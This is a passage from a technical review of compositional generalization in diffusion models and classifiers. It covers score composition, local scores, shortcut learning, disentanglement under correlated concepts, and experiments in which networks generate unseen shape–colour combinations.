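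G(z₁, z₂) = g₁(z₁) + g₂(z₂) + c z₁z₂,

with one constant c for each pixel.

The right pixel of the coloured object has this form, with c = 1. Three separate images could not determine c. But if shape and colour varied continuously, a training set covering even a small region of shapes and colours would be enough to measure c, which is how much the effect of colour changes as the shape changes. Going from circle to triangle changes s by 1, and going from red to blue changes k by 2, so the additive rule leaves out c · 1 · 2 = 2. Adding this to its answer of −1 gives the correct +1.

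The general proof uses the same idea. If interactions have limited order, the effect of one concept is a polynomial of limited degree in the others, and a polynomial's values on a small interval determine it everywhere. So if the true generator and the model both have interactions of limited order, and the model separates the concepts on the training scenes, it must also be correct on new combinations. Brady and colleagues proved this for interactions up to second order, with the additive case as first order, and conjecture that it holds for higher orders.

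Real pictures often violate the assumption. As a shape grows over a pixel, the pixel switches abruptly from the background colour to the object's colour, and a single product term cannot represent that change. The paper's experiments also do not test the theorem about new combinations, since they measured only how well a model separated objects in scenes like its training scenes.

### Combining diffusion models

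The theorems so far concern functions that map each list of concepts to one image. Diffusion models produce a distribution of images, and a popular way to combine two of them is to add their scores. To generate an oil painting of a particular dog, for example, one adds the scores of a model of that dog and a model of oil paintings, then subtracts the score of a general image model. The intended distribution is proportional to p₁(x)p₂(x)/p(x), which follows from Bayes' rule for images that meet both conditions.

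Bradley, Nakkiran and colleagues point out in *Mechanisms of Projective Composition of Diffusion Models* (2025) that this formula cannot produce images outside the training support. Suppose every training image contains one object, p₁ is the distribution of images with the object at the lower left, and p₂ is the distribution of images with the object at the upper right. An image with two objects has probability zero under both p₁ and p₂, so it also has probability zero under their combination.

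They therefore define success as preserving a chosen aspect of each distribution p_i. The user chooses a function Π_i that extracts this aspect, such as the style of an image or the pixels around one location. A new distribution is a projective composition if, for every i, Π_i(x) has the same distribution whether x is drawn from the new distribution or from p_i. This allows images that none of the original models could produce. There may be many projective compositions, or none.

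A simple construction starts from the score s_b of a background distribution and adds what each concept changes:

s(x) = s_b(x) + Σ_i [s_i(x) − s_b(x)].

Combining concepts this way provably works under a condition called factorized conditionals. Each p_i must match the background except in its own set of pixels, the sets must not overlap, and their contents must be independent. Each bracketed term is then zero outside its own set, so the sampler in effect pastes each object into its own patch. Because diffusion adds noise to every pixel separately, the condition still holds at every noise level, and an ordinary sampler produces the right distribution.

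With two concepts, this formula also adds two scores and subtracts a third, so the result depends on the choice of background. Bradley and colleagues tested this on CLEVR, a synthetic dataset of simple objects on a grey background. Using models trained on single objects, with an empty scene as the background, they could combine several objects before quality declined. They also tried images with one object at a random location as the background. This choice gives the Bayes formula, and the method failed, often producing no objects.

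The model could combine a yellow object with a blue, cyan or magenta one, but not with a red, green, brown or grey one. Yellow differs from the grey background mainly in the blue channel. The colours that worked have blue-channel values similar to the background's, so yellow and the other colour change roughly separate channels.

### Local scores in a single network

Someone who types "blue triangle" into an image generator uses one network with a new condition and does not combine several models by hand. Bradley (2025), in *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion*, adapts the theory to this case. The images are a conditional projective composition if each condition c_j controls its own set of pixels M_j and the sets are independent:

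p(x | all conditions) = p(remaining pixels | no condition) · Π_j p(x in M_j | c_j).

Bradley proves that this holds exactly when the score is local, meaning that the score at a pixel in M_j depends only on the pixels in M_j and on c_j. If the density is a product, its logarithm is a sum, and the gradient at a pixel includes only the term that contains that pixel. Conversely, if the score at each pixel does not depend on pixels in other sets, the mixed second derivative of the log density is zero for every pair of pixels from different sets. The log density then splits into a sum, and the density into a product.

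The proof describes the correct distribution for every set of conditions, including unseen ones, but it does not show that a network trained on some of them will learn local scores. To test this, Bradley trained networks to draw CLEVR objects at requested locations, then asked for more objects than any training image contained. Most networks received the locations as a 16 × 16 grid, and some received them as a list of coordinates in random order.

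| Condition and network | Trained on 1 object | Trained on 1–3 | Trained on 1–5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Grid, all objects marked** | 1 | 7 | 10 |
| **Grid, one object marked** | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **List, all objects included** | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| **Grid, one object marked, local network** | 5 | 9 | 10 |
| **List, all objects included, local network** | not tested | 9 | not tested |

*Largest number of objects that each network could draw, by a lenient criterion.*

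When trained on images of one to three objects with a complete grid, the network could draw seven objects. Of 1,024 images requested with seven, 79% had exactly seven and 20% had six. At high noise, when the layout of the scene takes shape, the network's scores were local, meaning that each location responded mainly to its own mark in the grid. The networks that failed lacked this property. Across several variants and stages of training, networks that responded more locally to the condition could go further beyond the training counts.

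Bradley tested whether locality causes the success by building it into the network. The local version denoises overlapping patches, each five grid cells wide, and receives only the part of the condition that falls inside the patch. With the same images and the same incomplete grids as before, the limit rose from two objects to nine. The failure returned when patches were as large as the whole image, which suggests that the restriction itself caused the improvement. However, the counts were less exact. When asked for nine objects, the local network drew nine in 34% of images, eight in 28% and ten in 31%. With the list condition, the local network often put objects in the wrong places.

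These experiments vary the three causes of confusion separately. When each training image had a single object, even the fully informed ordinary network was limited to one object, so the data mattered. Marking only one object in the grid reduced the limit from seven to two, with the same images. The ordinary network did worse with a list than with a grid, although a list contains at least as much information. Changing the network fixed both failures.

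Blue triangles are harder than extra objects, because shape and colour affect the same pixels. The theory still applies if some invertible transformation turns the image into features that shape and colour control separately. The network would have to learn a different version of that transformation for every noise level, because the transformation also changes the noise. Bradley looked for signs of such features in SDXL, a text-to-image model from 2023. If two concepts control separate features, the average changes they cause at the highest noise level must be perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of zero. Inside the network, the similarity was 0.27 to 0.33 between concepts of different kinds, such as an animal and an art style, and 0.41 to 0.47 between concepts of the same kind. The concepts are partly separated, but these values are far from zero, and even zero would not prove that the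 concepts control separate features.

### When the learned scores are wrong

The results on adding scores assume that the scores are correct. A real network learns them from training images, and a new combination requires it to estimate scores in regions where it has seen few or no images. Soiffer, Squires and colleagues (2026) argue in *Catastrophic Compositional Generation* that this is often the larger problem.

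They consider targets built from known distributions P_a by multiplying powers of their densities, P^w ∝ Π_a P_a^(w_a), which amounts to adding scores with weights w_a. Three distributions are involved. P\*^w combines the true distributions and is what the user wants. P_θ^w combines the distributions that the network has learned, and P̃ is what the sampler actually produces. For any distance d between distributions, going from P̃ to P\*^w directly cannot be longer than going by way of P_θ^w:

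d(P̃, P\*^w) ≤ d(P̃, P_θ^w) + d(P_θ^w, P\*^w).

The first term on the right is the inference-time approximation error, which arises because the sampler does not draw exactly from the combination of the learned distributions. The second term is the score estimation error, which would remain even with a perfect sampler. The inequality gives an upper bound, so the two errors can partly cancel.

Two Gaussians with mean zero show that the sampler can fail even when the scores are perfect. Let their variances be r and 1/r, and give each a weight of ½. Multiplying the densities averages the inverses of the variances, so the target has variance

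1 / (½ · 1/r + ½ · r) = 2r / (1 + r²).

The sampler, however, has to work with noisy versions of the two Gaussians. Let v₁ and v₂ be their variances at noise level t. Adding noise changes each according to

d(ln v_i)/dt = m(t) + g(t)/v_i,

where m and g depend only on the noise schedule. A Gaussian with variance v_i has score −x/v_i, so the sampler uses the average −x(½/v₁ + ½/v₂). With this score, the variance V of its samples in the deterministic form of denoising follows

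d(ln V)/dt = m(t) + g(t)(½/v₁ + ½/v₂) = ½ d(ln v₁)/dt + ½ d(ln v₂)/dt.

At full noise all three variances equal 1. Going back to zero noise therefore gives ln V = ½ ln r + ½ ln(1/r) = 0, so V = 1 for every r. For r = 0.1 the target variance is 0.198, so the sampler's variance is five times too large. For r = 0.01 it is fifty times too large, and the factor grows without limit as r approaches 0.

Feynman–Kac correction, a 2025 method, addresses this error. It runs many samples, called particles, in parallel. At each step, it uses the scores to calculate how far the sampler is drifting from the intended combination and weights each particle to compensate. It then copies particles with high weights and drops those with low weights. If the scores are exact, using more particles generally brings the result closer to the target.

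Soiffer and colleagues proved that when the conditionals factorize, the correction has no effect because there is no drift to correct. With learned scores, the terms that should cancel do not, so the method selects particles according to the network's errors.

A test of this used two-dimensional Gaussians. One source had variance 10 in the first coordinate and 1 in the second, another had the reverse, and a third distribution served as the background. With a background variance of 1 in both coordinates, the target has variance 10 in both. Many target points are large in both coordinates, but the sources have many points that are large in one and few that are large in both. This resembles a training set with many triangles and many blue things but hardly any blue triangles. A wide background instead gives a narrow target that the training data cover well.

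| Target | Learned scores, 1 particle | Learned scores, 256 particles | Exact scores, 1 particle | Exact scores, 256 particles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Covered, factorized** | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| **Covered, not factorized** | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| **Poorly covered, factorized** | 0.39 | 2.82 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| **Poorly covered, not factorized** | 0.85 | 2.83 | 0.64 | 0.08 |

*Sliced Wasserstein distance from the target (lower is better), for a network trained on 10,000 samples. A single particle means no correction.*

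With exact scores, the correction reduced the error from 0.64 to 0.08 in the hardest case. With learned scores, it more than tripled the error in that case and multiplied it by seven in the factorized case. The result was milder for more complicated mixtures of Gaussians, where 16 particles lowered the error for a poorly covered target from 3.96 to 2.17, but with 256 it rose back to 2.67. In the factorized case with poor coverage, separate networks for each distribution had an error of 0.76 before any correction, compared with 0.39 for one shared network.

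Soiffer and colleagues also trained a model on artificial photographs of rooms. The correction helped the model produce both a couch and a painting when rooms with both were common in training. When such rooms made up only about one in sixty training images, the model often produced one without the other, and the correction mainly added distortions. A couch and a coffee table, which take up the same floor space, never appeared together in the samples shown. The paper shows example images for this experiment but gives no success rates.

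The paper proves the formulas for Gaussians and the result about factorized conditionals. It only conjectures the broader claim that, in some realistic settings, no method applied at sampling time can efficiently produce the target from a diffusion model that was trained only to estimate scores for the observed conditions and not designed for new combinations. The experiments tested plain score addition and one correction method, so they cannot rule out all others, and the paper does not prove how large the score estimation error must be.

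Bradley's successes are compatible with these failures. In the factorized Gaussian case, the correct score for the first coordinate depends only on that coordinate, and large values of it are common in training. A network restricted to one coordinate at a time would therefore receive only inputs like those in training. The network that Soiffer and colleagues trained received both coordinates together, so points that were large in both were unlike its training data. Nobody has compared the two kinds of network on Soiffer and colleagues' data, but this difference would explain why local networks can generalize further from the same training images.

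### Conditions that omit or distort a concept

These theorems all concern the support of the concepts or the form of the generator, and none directly models a corrupted condition. The autoencoders of Lachapelle and colleagues and of Brady and colleagues receive no condition, while Wiedemer and colleagues give their model the exact concepts, h = z. The results on diffusion models take the distribution for each condition as given and do not address whether the training captions described it correctly. These results therefore do not cover the coarse and incomplete conditions that Farid and colleagues distinguish.

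An additive generator does not remove this gap. In the earlier calculation with the hidden colour word, the predicted colour was additive in the true concepts, since shape contributed nothing. But the model received only the words, and once some captions omitted "red", the colour was no longer additive in shape and colour word, so the additive fit moved away from blue. A guarantee for this case would have to restrict the mixing function M as well as G.

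## Evidence from classifiers and autoencoders

Several rules can fit the same training data, and no theorem about the generator establishes which one an ordinary network will learn. Researchers have studied this question mostly in image classifiers. The usual experiment trains a network on images that contain two cues to the label, then tests it on images where the cues indicate different labels. One cue is the core feature, which the experimenter wants the network to use, and the other is a shortcut feature that is easier to learn.

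### Simplicity bias

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built a test from pairs of small pictures, with a handwritten 0 or 1 stacked on top of a car or a truck. Zeros always came with cars and ones with trucks, so either half was enough to give the label, but the digits are much easier to tell apart.

Four standard image networks reached 100% accuracy on these pictures. To find out which half the networks used, Shah and colleagues replaced one half of each test image with the same half of another image, chosen at random. Replacing the digits made the networks' answers no better than chance, while replacing the vehicles had no effect, even on the distribution of the networks' scores. Yet GoogLeNet, one of the four, reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the vehicles alone.

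Simplicity bias is the tendency of standard training to find simple rules. Shah and colleagues measure a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to reach the best accuracy the feature allows. They also used this measure to test whether a network would learn a simple rule when a more complex one was more accurate. In one dataset, each example was a list of 50 numbers. A rule with a single threshold on the first number could reach only 95% accuracy because of noise. Along each of the other 49 numbers, the two classes alternated in seven bands, so a rule based on any one of them needs six thresholds, but it is always right.

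Small networks scored about 95% on new examples from this dataset. Randomising the first number reduced their accuracy to chance, while randomising the other 49 made no difference. When Shah and colleagues removed the first number from the data, the same networks learned the bands and reached 100%. So the networks had enough examples and capacity to learn the better rule, but a simpler, less accurate cue prevented them from learning it. An extensive search over learning rates and other training settings did not help. On these datasets, combining several networks or training them on deliberately perturbed inputs did not help either.

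The paper also proves a version of the result for a one-hidden-layer network trained on data with one simple and one banded coordinate. After a few training steps, the weights on the simple coordinate are roughly √d times larger than those on the banded one, where d is the number of coordinates. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that such work relied on semi-synthetic data because it had no general definition of a feature, and they define one for one-hidden-layer networks.

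### Gradient starvation

Simplicity bias describes what networks learn, but not why the easy cue crowds out the other one. One explanation starts from the cross-entropy loss, which most classifiers minimise. With two classes labelled y = −1 and y = +1 and a network output ŷ, the loss for one example is

log(1 + exp(−m)), with m = yŷ.

The margin m is large when the network is confidently right. How much a training example changes the network's weights depends on the slope of the logistic loss, which has size 1/(1 + exp(m)). This falls from 0.5 at m = 0 to 0.007 at m = 5. Once the network uses an easy cue to answer confidently and correctly, the examples barely change its weights, and it stops learning cues that take longer to learn.

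An invented example shows how a linear classifier can come to rely mostly on the stronger of two correlated cues. Suppose the cues always agree in training and the weights start at zero. Each weight grows in proportion to its cue's strength, so each cue's contribution to the margin grows in proportion to the square of that strength. Training stops when the margin reaches 5. If the cues are equally strong, each contributes 2.5. If the first is three times as strong, it contributes 4.5 and the second only 0.5. On a test image where the cues disagree and the second is right, the margin is 0.5 − 4.5 = −4, so the classifier is 98% confident in the wrong answer.

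*Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020) defines one feature as starving another if strengthening the first lowers the trained network's response to the second. The paper proves that this happens in very wide networks, whose output is nearly a linear function of their weights, when two features differ in strength and training couples them slightly. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) had introduced the term for cases where a feature that occurs in every example of a class slows the learning of one that occurs in only some of them.

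Pezeshki and colleagues compare gradient starvation to learning from a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every position. A student who follows the arrows makes no mistakes, and so has no reason to learn chess. They add that starvation can be useful, because it may keep a network from fitting weak features that are only noise.

For their test on photographs, Pezeshki and colleagues trained a network to tell blond hair from dark hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. Only 1,387 of the 162,000 training images showed blond men. A standard network, ResNet-50, classified 94.6% of all test images correctly but only 40.4% of those showing blond men. They then replaced the usual penalty on large weights with a penalty on large outputs, which limits the response to the strong feature and lets the response to the weaker one grow. Accuracy on blond men rose to 83.2%,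 while overall accuracy fell to 91.6%.

The theory predicts this gain, but the evidence is indirect because the experiment did not measure starved gradients. The version of the penalty that produced the gain also had four settings to tune, two for each hair colour.

### Predictivity and availability

Both explanations say that some features are easier to learn than others, but in most datasets the easy feature also differs in how well it predicts the label. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* varies the two properties separately. Its predictivity ρ is the probability that the sign of a feature matches the label. Its availability depends mainly on an amplification factor α. Each feature z is a single number, and the network receives the sum

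x = α_s z_s w_s + α_c z_c w_c,

where s stands for shortcut, c for core, and w_s and w_c are random directions of length 1 in a space of 100 dimensions. Changing z_s by one unit moves the input by α_s. Amplification is therefore the same quantity as the concept signal |∂G/∂z_i| that Park and colleagues propose for generators.

Because the two features are correlated, even an ideal classifier partly relies on the shortcut. The experiments therefore measure shortcut bias, which is how much more a network relies on the shortcut than the ideal classifier does, on a scale from −1 to 1. When both features were 90% predictive, networks relied more on the more available one. With enough amplification, they relied mainly on the shortcut even when it was the less predictive feature, and one such network had a bias of 0.53. Deeper networks had a larger bias, and networks without nonlinear units had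 hardly any.

For a wide network with one nonlinear hidden layer, the paper derives how the two properties trade off. Let μ be the distance of each class's average from zero, in standard deviations, so that a larger μ means a more predictive feature. The network is more sensitive to the shortcut when

α_s μ_s > α_c μ_c.

A core feature with 90% predictivity has μ = 1.28, and a shortcut with 85% has μ = 1.04. By this formula, the network relies more on the shortcut once the shortcut's amplification is 1.24 times that of the core feature. A shortcut with 60% predictivity would need about five times the core feature's amplification. The derivation replaces the network with an approximation and assumes that each class varies little around its average, so these thresholds are rough.

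In images, a feature can become more available by covering more pixels. In one experiment, each image contained a circle and a square, and the colour of each shape helped predict the label. A ResNet-18 network relied too much on the circle when it was four times as large as the square, even if the circle's colour predicted the label less reliably. Another experiment used Waterbirds, a dataset that pastes photographs of land and water birds onto land and water backgrounds. Enlarging the bird, removing patches of the background or turning the background grey all improved accuracy on birds shown in the wrong habitat. This helps explain why backgrounds are common shortcuts.

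Outside such designed data, the two properties are harder to separate. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) measures availability in trained networks and finds that a shortcut's measured availability rises with its correlation with the true label. When a dataset contains several shortcuts, the measure can also miss one that the network learns later than the others.

### Retraining the last layer

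A network may learn to detect a feature without using it in its answers. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) tested this on the Waterbirds dataset in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. They varied how often bird type and background matched in training, then measured accuracy on whichever of the four combinations the network classified worst. They also tested the same networks on images of birds against a plain grey background.

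| Training images with matching background | Original backgrounds | Grey background |
|---|---|---|
| **50%** | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| **95%** | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| **100%** | 38.4% | 94% |

*Accuracy on the worst group of test images.*

Even the network trained without any pictures of birds in the wrong habitat recognised birds almost perfectly when the background was removed. Its output for a whole picture was close to the sum of its outputs for the bird alone and the background alone. The network had learned both features, but a misleading background affected its output more than the bird did.

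If the errors come from how the network weights its features, changing those weights should be enough to fix them. Kirichenko and colleagues replaced only the network's last layer, which computes a weighted sum of the features that the earlier layers extract. They trained the new layer on a small set of images in which all four groups were equally common. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA. Average accuracy fell by about four points on both, because the shortcut helps on images that resemble the training data.

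These networks had first learned to classify ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, so they may have already learned to recognize birds and hair there. To check this, Kirichenko and colleagues also trained networks from scratch on stacked pictures like those of Shah and colleagues. When the digit always matched the label, the networks misclassified every picture in the worst group of mismatched pictures, as simplicity bias predicts. Yet when the lower half showed another digit or a piece of clothing, a new last layer could still identify it with high accuracy. But for the original pairing of digits with cars and trucks, retraining the last layer worked well only if at least 1% of the training pictures broke the correlation.

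A network that relies on a shortcut may still have learned the alternative. Retraining only the last layer recovers more of it in some cases than in others. Networks trained on ImageNet tend to classify objects by texture rather than shape. On images where the two conflict, a standard ResNet-50 followed the shape 21% of the time. Retraining its last layer on images without the usual textures raised this to 34%, but a whole network trained on those images reached 81%.

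The repair also needs enough labelled examples. *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders* (Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues, 2026) tested it on photographs of skin tumours. In the training data, a coloured bandage appeared beside half of the benign tumours but only 0.5% of the malignant ones. Training a new last layer on 200 labelled images from each group raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on the worst group from 33.5% to 73.0%. With only 25 images from each group, accuracy fell from 33.5% to 20.6%.

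Ahsan and colleagues' own method keeps the original last layer and changes its input with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that re-expresses the features as a longer list in which only a few entries are active at a time. They set the 1% of entries most correlated with the bandage to zero and passed the result to the last layer. With 25 images from each group, this gave 74.9%. Using only images of benign tumours, with and without bandages, worked almost as well. On Waterbirds, however, an older network called AlexNet did better with a new last layer than with this method.

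### Correlated concepts in autoencoders

A classifier only has to predict the label, whereas an autoencoder has to keep all the information required to rebuild the image. Training should therefore not make an autoencoder drop a concept, but the autoencoder can still blend two concepts in its code. Images alone cannot rule out such blends, even when the concepts are independent. *On Disentangled Representations Learned From Correlated Data* shows that when the concepts are correlated, a model that assumes independence fits the data best if it blends them, so training pushes it away from the true concepts.

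The size of the push is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose an object's width z₁ and height z₂ are Gaussian with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.8. A model that gives each of them its own entry, and treats the entries as independent, loses

−½ ln(1 − 0.8²) = 0.51

in average log-likelihood per image. It loses nothing if it uses these entries instead:

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√3.6, u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√0.4.

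These are independent and have variance 1. The first stands for overall size and the second for elongation, so increasing u₁ to make the object wider also makes it taller.

The blended code has lost no information, so a few labels are enough to recover the width and height from it. The width is z₁ = 0.95u₁ + 0.32u₂, and the height is z₂ = 0.95u₁ − 0.32u₂. In this noise-free linear case, all the weights can be found from two images with known widths and heights, provided that their codes are not multiples of each other. A real code is noisy and nonlinear and would need more labels. Retraining the last layer works on the same principle, because the missing concept is already present and the labels are needed only to learn how to read it out.

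Labels do not help, however, if the method still requires the representations of different concepts to be independent. *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (2021) studies models trained with the correct value of every concept. A common method divides the code into one part for each concept and minimises the information that the parts share. If width and height are correlated, accurate parts must share information, so the method can remove it only by making them inaccurate. The paper recommends conditional independence instead, which allows the parts to be as correlated as the concepts are.

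*Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support* (2022) relaxes the independence requirement in another way, by considering which combinations occur but not how often. A support is factorised if every value of one concept occurs with every value of the others. Independence implies factorised support, but the reverse does not hold. For example, shape and colour can be strongly correlated, with only one triangle in a thousand being blue, while all four combinations of red or blue with circle or triangle still occur. The weaker requirement suits real data better because real concepts are usually correlated but few combinations are impossible.

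The method measures how far a code is from this condition with the Hausdorff distance, which here is the largest distance from any possible combination of code values to the nearest combination that occurs. Suppose the values of two concepts fill a square from −1 to 1 in both directions, with any correlation. The true concepts have distance 0, since every combination occurs. Rotating the square by 45 degrees turns it into a diamond. Its two coordinates now range from −√2 to √2 but never take extreme values together, so the distance is 1. The rotated code therefore fails the criterion, although it might do better than the true concepts on a test for correlation.

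Adding this criterion to existing methods improved disentanglement on common benchmarks by more than 60% in relative terms, across many kinds of correlation. The criterion does not exclude every blend, because a map can twist the inside of the square without moving its edges.

The criterion also fails when a combination is missing. Without blue triangles, the true code for shape and colour has a gap. A code that treats the three remaining kinds of picture as values of a single concept has no gap, so the criterion would favour the wrong code. Factorised support therefore helps with correlation but not with unseen combinations.

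### Tests of vision-language models

The classifiers in most of these experiments learned a single task from a dataset with a known flaw. Vision-language models learn from huge collections of images and text whose correlations nobody fully knows. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) therefore gave GPT-4o 55,911 multiple-choice questions about images and collected the 11,225 it got wrong. GPT-4o and then human annotators picked out errors that a spurious cue seemed to explain. For example, an umbrella can lead a model to call the weather rainy even though the sun is visible.

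Yang and colleagues tested each suspected cue by generating ten images with it and ten without it. They kept a case only if the cue reduced the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 percentage points or more. Most of the 124 remaining cases involved objects that often occur together or one object that dominates the picture.

None of the fifteen models tested did better than random guessing on the 124 original images. The best scored 37.9%, compared with 40.7% for guessing, although the same models scored between 64% and 85% on ordinary questions from the same sources. The benchmark exaggerates this failure because it consists of questions that GPT-4o had already answered wrongly. On the artificial images, which are a fairer test, the best model, o4-mini, scored 51.5%. All fifteen models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores do not describe current models.

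A prompt warning GPT-4o about spurious cues raised its score on the original images from 16% to 42%. Extra training had a larger effect when Yang and colleagues trained two open models on artificial images of some cues and tested them on others.

| Extra training | Qwen, new cues | Qwen, ordinary questions | Llama, new cues | Llama, ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 35.2% | 81.2% | 41.6% | 73.4% |
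| **Images with spurious cues** | 78.4% | 67.2% | 80.0% | 56.8% |
| **Both kinds of image** | 64.8% | 74.5% | 71.2% | 64.7% |

*Accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Llama-3.2-11B on original images and ordinary questions.*

Yang and colleagues conclude that the models learned a general ability to ignore the dominant cue, and that some of their accuracy on ordinary questions had come from relying on such cues. But the models may instead have learned to avoid obvious answers, because the most obvious answer was wrong in every extra training example with a spurious cue. This would also explain the results, since avoiding obvious answers would help with new cues and hurt on ordinary questions, where the obvious answer is usually right.

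This approach finds only correlations that cause a wrong answer. *SPELUNKA* (Parent, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) looks for correlations in image search, where there may be no right answer. It audits models from the CLIP, SigLIP and AIMv2 families, which score how well an image matches a text. For a query such as "person", the method uses another model to caption a large set of pictures of people, then extracts the objects and descriptions from the captions. It compares how often each object or description occurs among the pictures the audited model ranks highest with how often it occurs in the whole set.

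The captions may be biased too, but Parent and colleagues show that this need not invalidate the comparison. Suppose smiling is mentioned in the captions of a fraction a of the pictures that show it and a fraction b of those that do not. If the share of pictures that show smiling is Δ higher among the top-ranked pictures than among the rest, the expected difference in the captions is (a − b)Δ. With a = 0.8 and b = 0.1, a true difference of 20 points appears as 14. The sign is right as long as a is larger than b. This requires a and b to be the same for top-ranked pictures as for the rest, which could fail if the captioning model and the search model share a bias.

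For the query "person", one AIMv2 model ranked pictures of Asian women 19 percentage points higher than their share of the dataset would suggest, and pictures of smiling people 12 points higher. Parent and colleagues repeated the test on a second collection of faces. Of the 15 associations they could compare, 14 had the same direction in both collections, which suggests that the associations come from the models and not from one dataset.

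The paper's headline figure is an AUROC of 0.93, averaged over queries on four datasets. This means that a classifier using 16 of the discovered descriptions would rank a random top picture above a random other picture 93% of the time. This shows that the descriptions predict the ranking well, but not that they are spurious. Similarly, in a check on Waterbirds, the method found words such as "ocean" and "trees" in the captions, which shows that it notices backgrounds but not that it links them to the kind of bird.

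### From reading a concept to drawing it

All the classifiers and vision-language models above read concepts from an image. A conditional generator produces an image from concepts, which changes what counts as an easy cue. A large patch of colour is an easy input for a classifier, but in a generator the colour is part of the output, and the competing inputs are words such as "red" and "triangle". How easily the network can use a word is separate from how strongly the concept changes the image. A strong effect on the image might even help the network learn the word, because a wrong colour over many pixels adds a lot to the training error.

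Pezeshki and colleagues proved their theorem for cross-entropy, but diffusion models minimise a squared error. Some competition between cues remains under squared error, which also gives 90% of the credit to the stronger cue in the example with two cues of unequal strength. Two words that always occur together in captions could divide the credit for a colour in the same way, but none of the classifier experiments tests this.

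Autoencoders are more relevant than classifiers because their decoders produce images. If width and height share an entry of the code, changing that entry changes both, much as asking for a triangle may also make it red. But an autoencoder learns its own code, while the user of a text-to-image model has to work with words that other people chose, which may leave a concept out. The autoencoder results are therefore evidence about correlated concepts in the data, but they cannot show the effect of an incomplete caption.

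Last-layer retraining in classifiers suggests that a generator that draws a red triangle when asked for a blue one may still be able to draw the blue one if the request is given in another form. Only an experiment on a generator can establish this.

Shortcuts in classifiers also affect how researchers measure generators, because many experiments use a probe to classify what a generated picture shows. If the probe was trained to recognize shapes using only red circles, blue circles and red triangles, every blue object in its training data was a circle. It could then misclassify a correctly generated blue triangle as a circle, and researchers would attribute the error to the generator. The probe therefore needs training images of all four combinations, including the one withheld from the generator.

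## Experiments that hide a colour word

The most direct way to find out which rule a generator follows is to train it on three combinations and ask it for the fourth. Park and colleagues did this with small diffusion models, first with complete conditions and then with the word "red" missing from some of them. They based their design on an earlier experiment by several of the same researchers.

### A forerunner with eight kinds of object

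In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) generated 5,000 images of 28 × 28 pixels, each showing one object. The object was a circle or a triangle, large or small, and red or blue, giving eight combinations. The condition was three binary digits, one for each concept. They chose digits over captions because a text encoder may blend concepts before the diffusion model receives them.

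The training set contained large red circles and the three combinations that differ from them in one concept: large red triangles, small red circles and large blue circles. (One list in the paper describes the small circle as blue, but the results fit only a red one.) It left out the other four combinations. Three of these differ from the nearest training combination in one concept, so their "concept distance" is 1, while the small blue triangle has a distance of 2.

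The network learned the combinations in order of distance. By the fourth epoch (pass through the training images), it drew roughly the right shapes and sizes. Until about the tenth, nearly everything came out red, like three of the four kinds of training image. Blue appeared in the combinations at distance 1 around the twentieth epoch, and in small triangles around the fortieth. With complete conditions and enough training, the network could draw all four unseen combinations.

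The last step looked sudden. Okawa and colleagues explain this by multiplication, since an image counts as correct only if its shape, size and colour are all correct. In their simplified model, a network acquires each of n skills with probability p at every time step and never forgets one. After t steps it has all of them with probability

(1 − (1 − p)^t)^n.

With p = 0.1, the chance of having a given skill after ten steps is 65%, but the chance of having all three is only 28%. This model treats the skills as equally hard, but in the real network they were not. The network learned colour much later than shape and size, so the jump for small blue triangles mostly marks when it learned to make them blue.

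The network also needed more examples to learn some concepts than others. About ten images of large blue circles were enough for it to start changing colours, but it learned to change shapes only once the number of images of large red triangles passed a threshold.

A different set of training images produced a shortcut. It contained large red circles, large red triangles, large blue circles and small blue triangles, so every small object was a triangle. When asked for a small circle of either colour, the network drew a small triangle. The condition had given the shape correctly for every training image, so incomplete labels cannot explain the error. Adding large blue triangles and training further did not correct the error, and adding small circles made the network lose combinations it had already learned.

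Okawa and colleagues also tried two mirrored versions of this design, each reversing one axis. The network made the same mistake in one and drew everything correctly in the other. The outcome therefore depends on which values the gaps affect, as well as on the pattern of gaps.

Success in such a small world may not carry over to larger ones. *When Do Diffusion Models learn to Generate Multiple Objects?* (2026) reports controlled experiments on scenes with several objects, in which the models' ability to form new combinations collapsed as the training data left out more combinations.

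### Concept signal and the order of learning

Park and colleagues studied two concepts at a time. Most of their experiments used circles that were large or small and red or blue, at random positions in 32 × 32 pixel images. The training set had 2,048 images each of large red, large blue and small red circles, and no small blue ones. The condition consisted of four numbers, one for the size and three for the amounts of red, green and blue.

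A second network served as the probe. The main text describes it as trained on the generator's own training data, which would mean it had never seen a small blue circle. An appendix describes 4,096 new images for each class, with more variation, and an accuracy of 100% on test images. The appendix does not list the classes, so it is unclear whether the probe learned from all four combinations.

The first experiments varied the concept signal, which is how strongly the image changes when a concept changes. For a strong colour signal, red was (0.9, 0.1, 0.1) and blue was (0.1, 0.1, 0.9). For a weak one, red was (0.6, 0.4, 0.4) and blue was (0.4, 0.4, 0.6), so the two colours differed by a quarter as much. The random variation within each colour shrank by the same factor, so that the network could not reach the new combination just by interpolating between neighbouring shades. Park and colleagues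 defined learning speed as one divided by the number of training steps needed to reach 80% accuracy on small blue circles. The network learned colour faster when the colour difference was larger, and the same was true of size.

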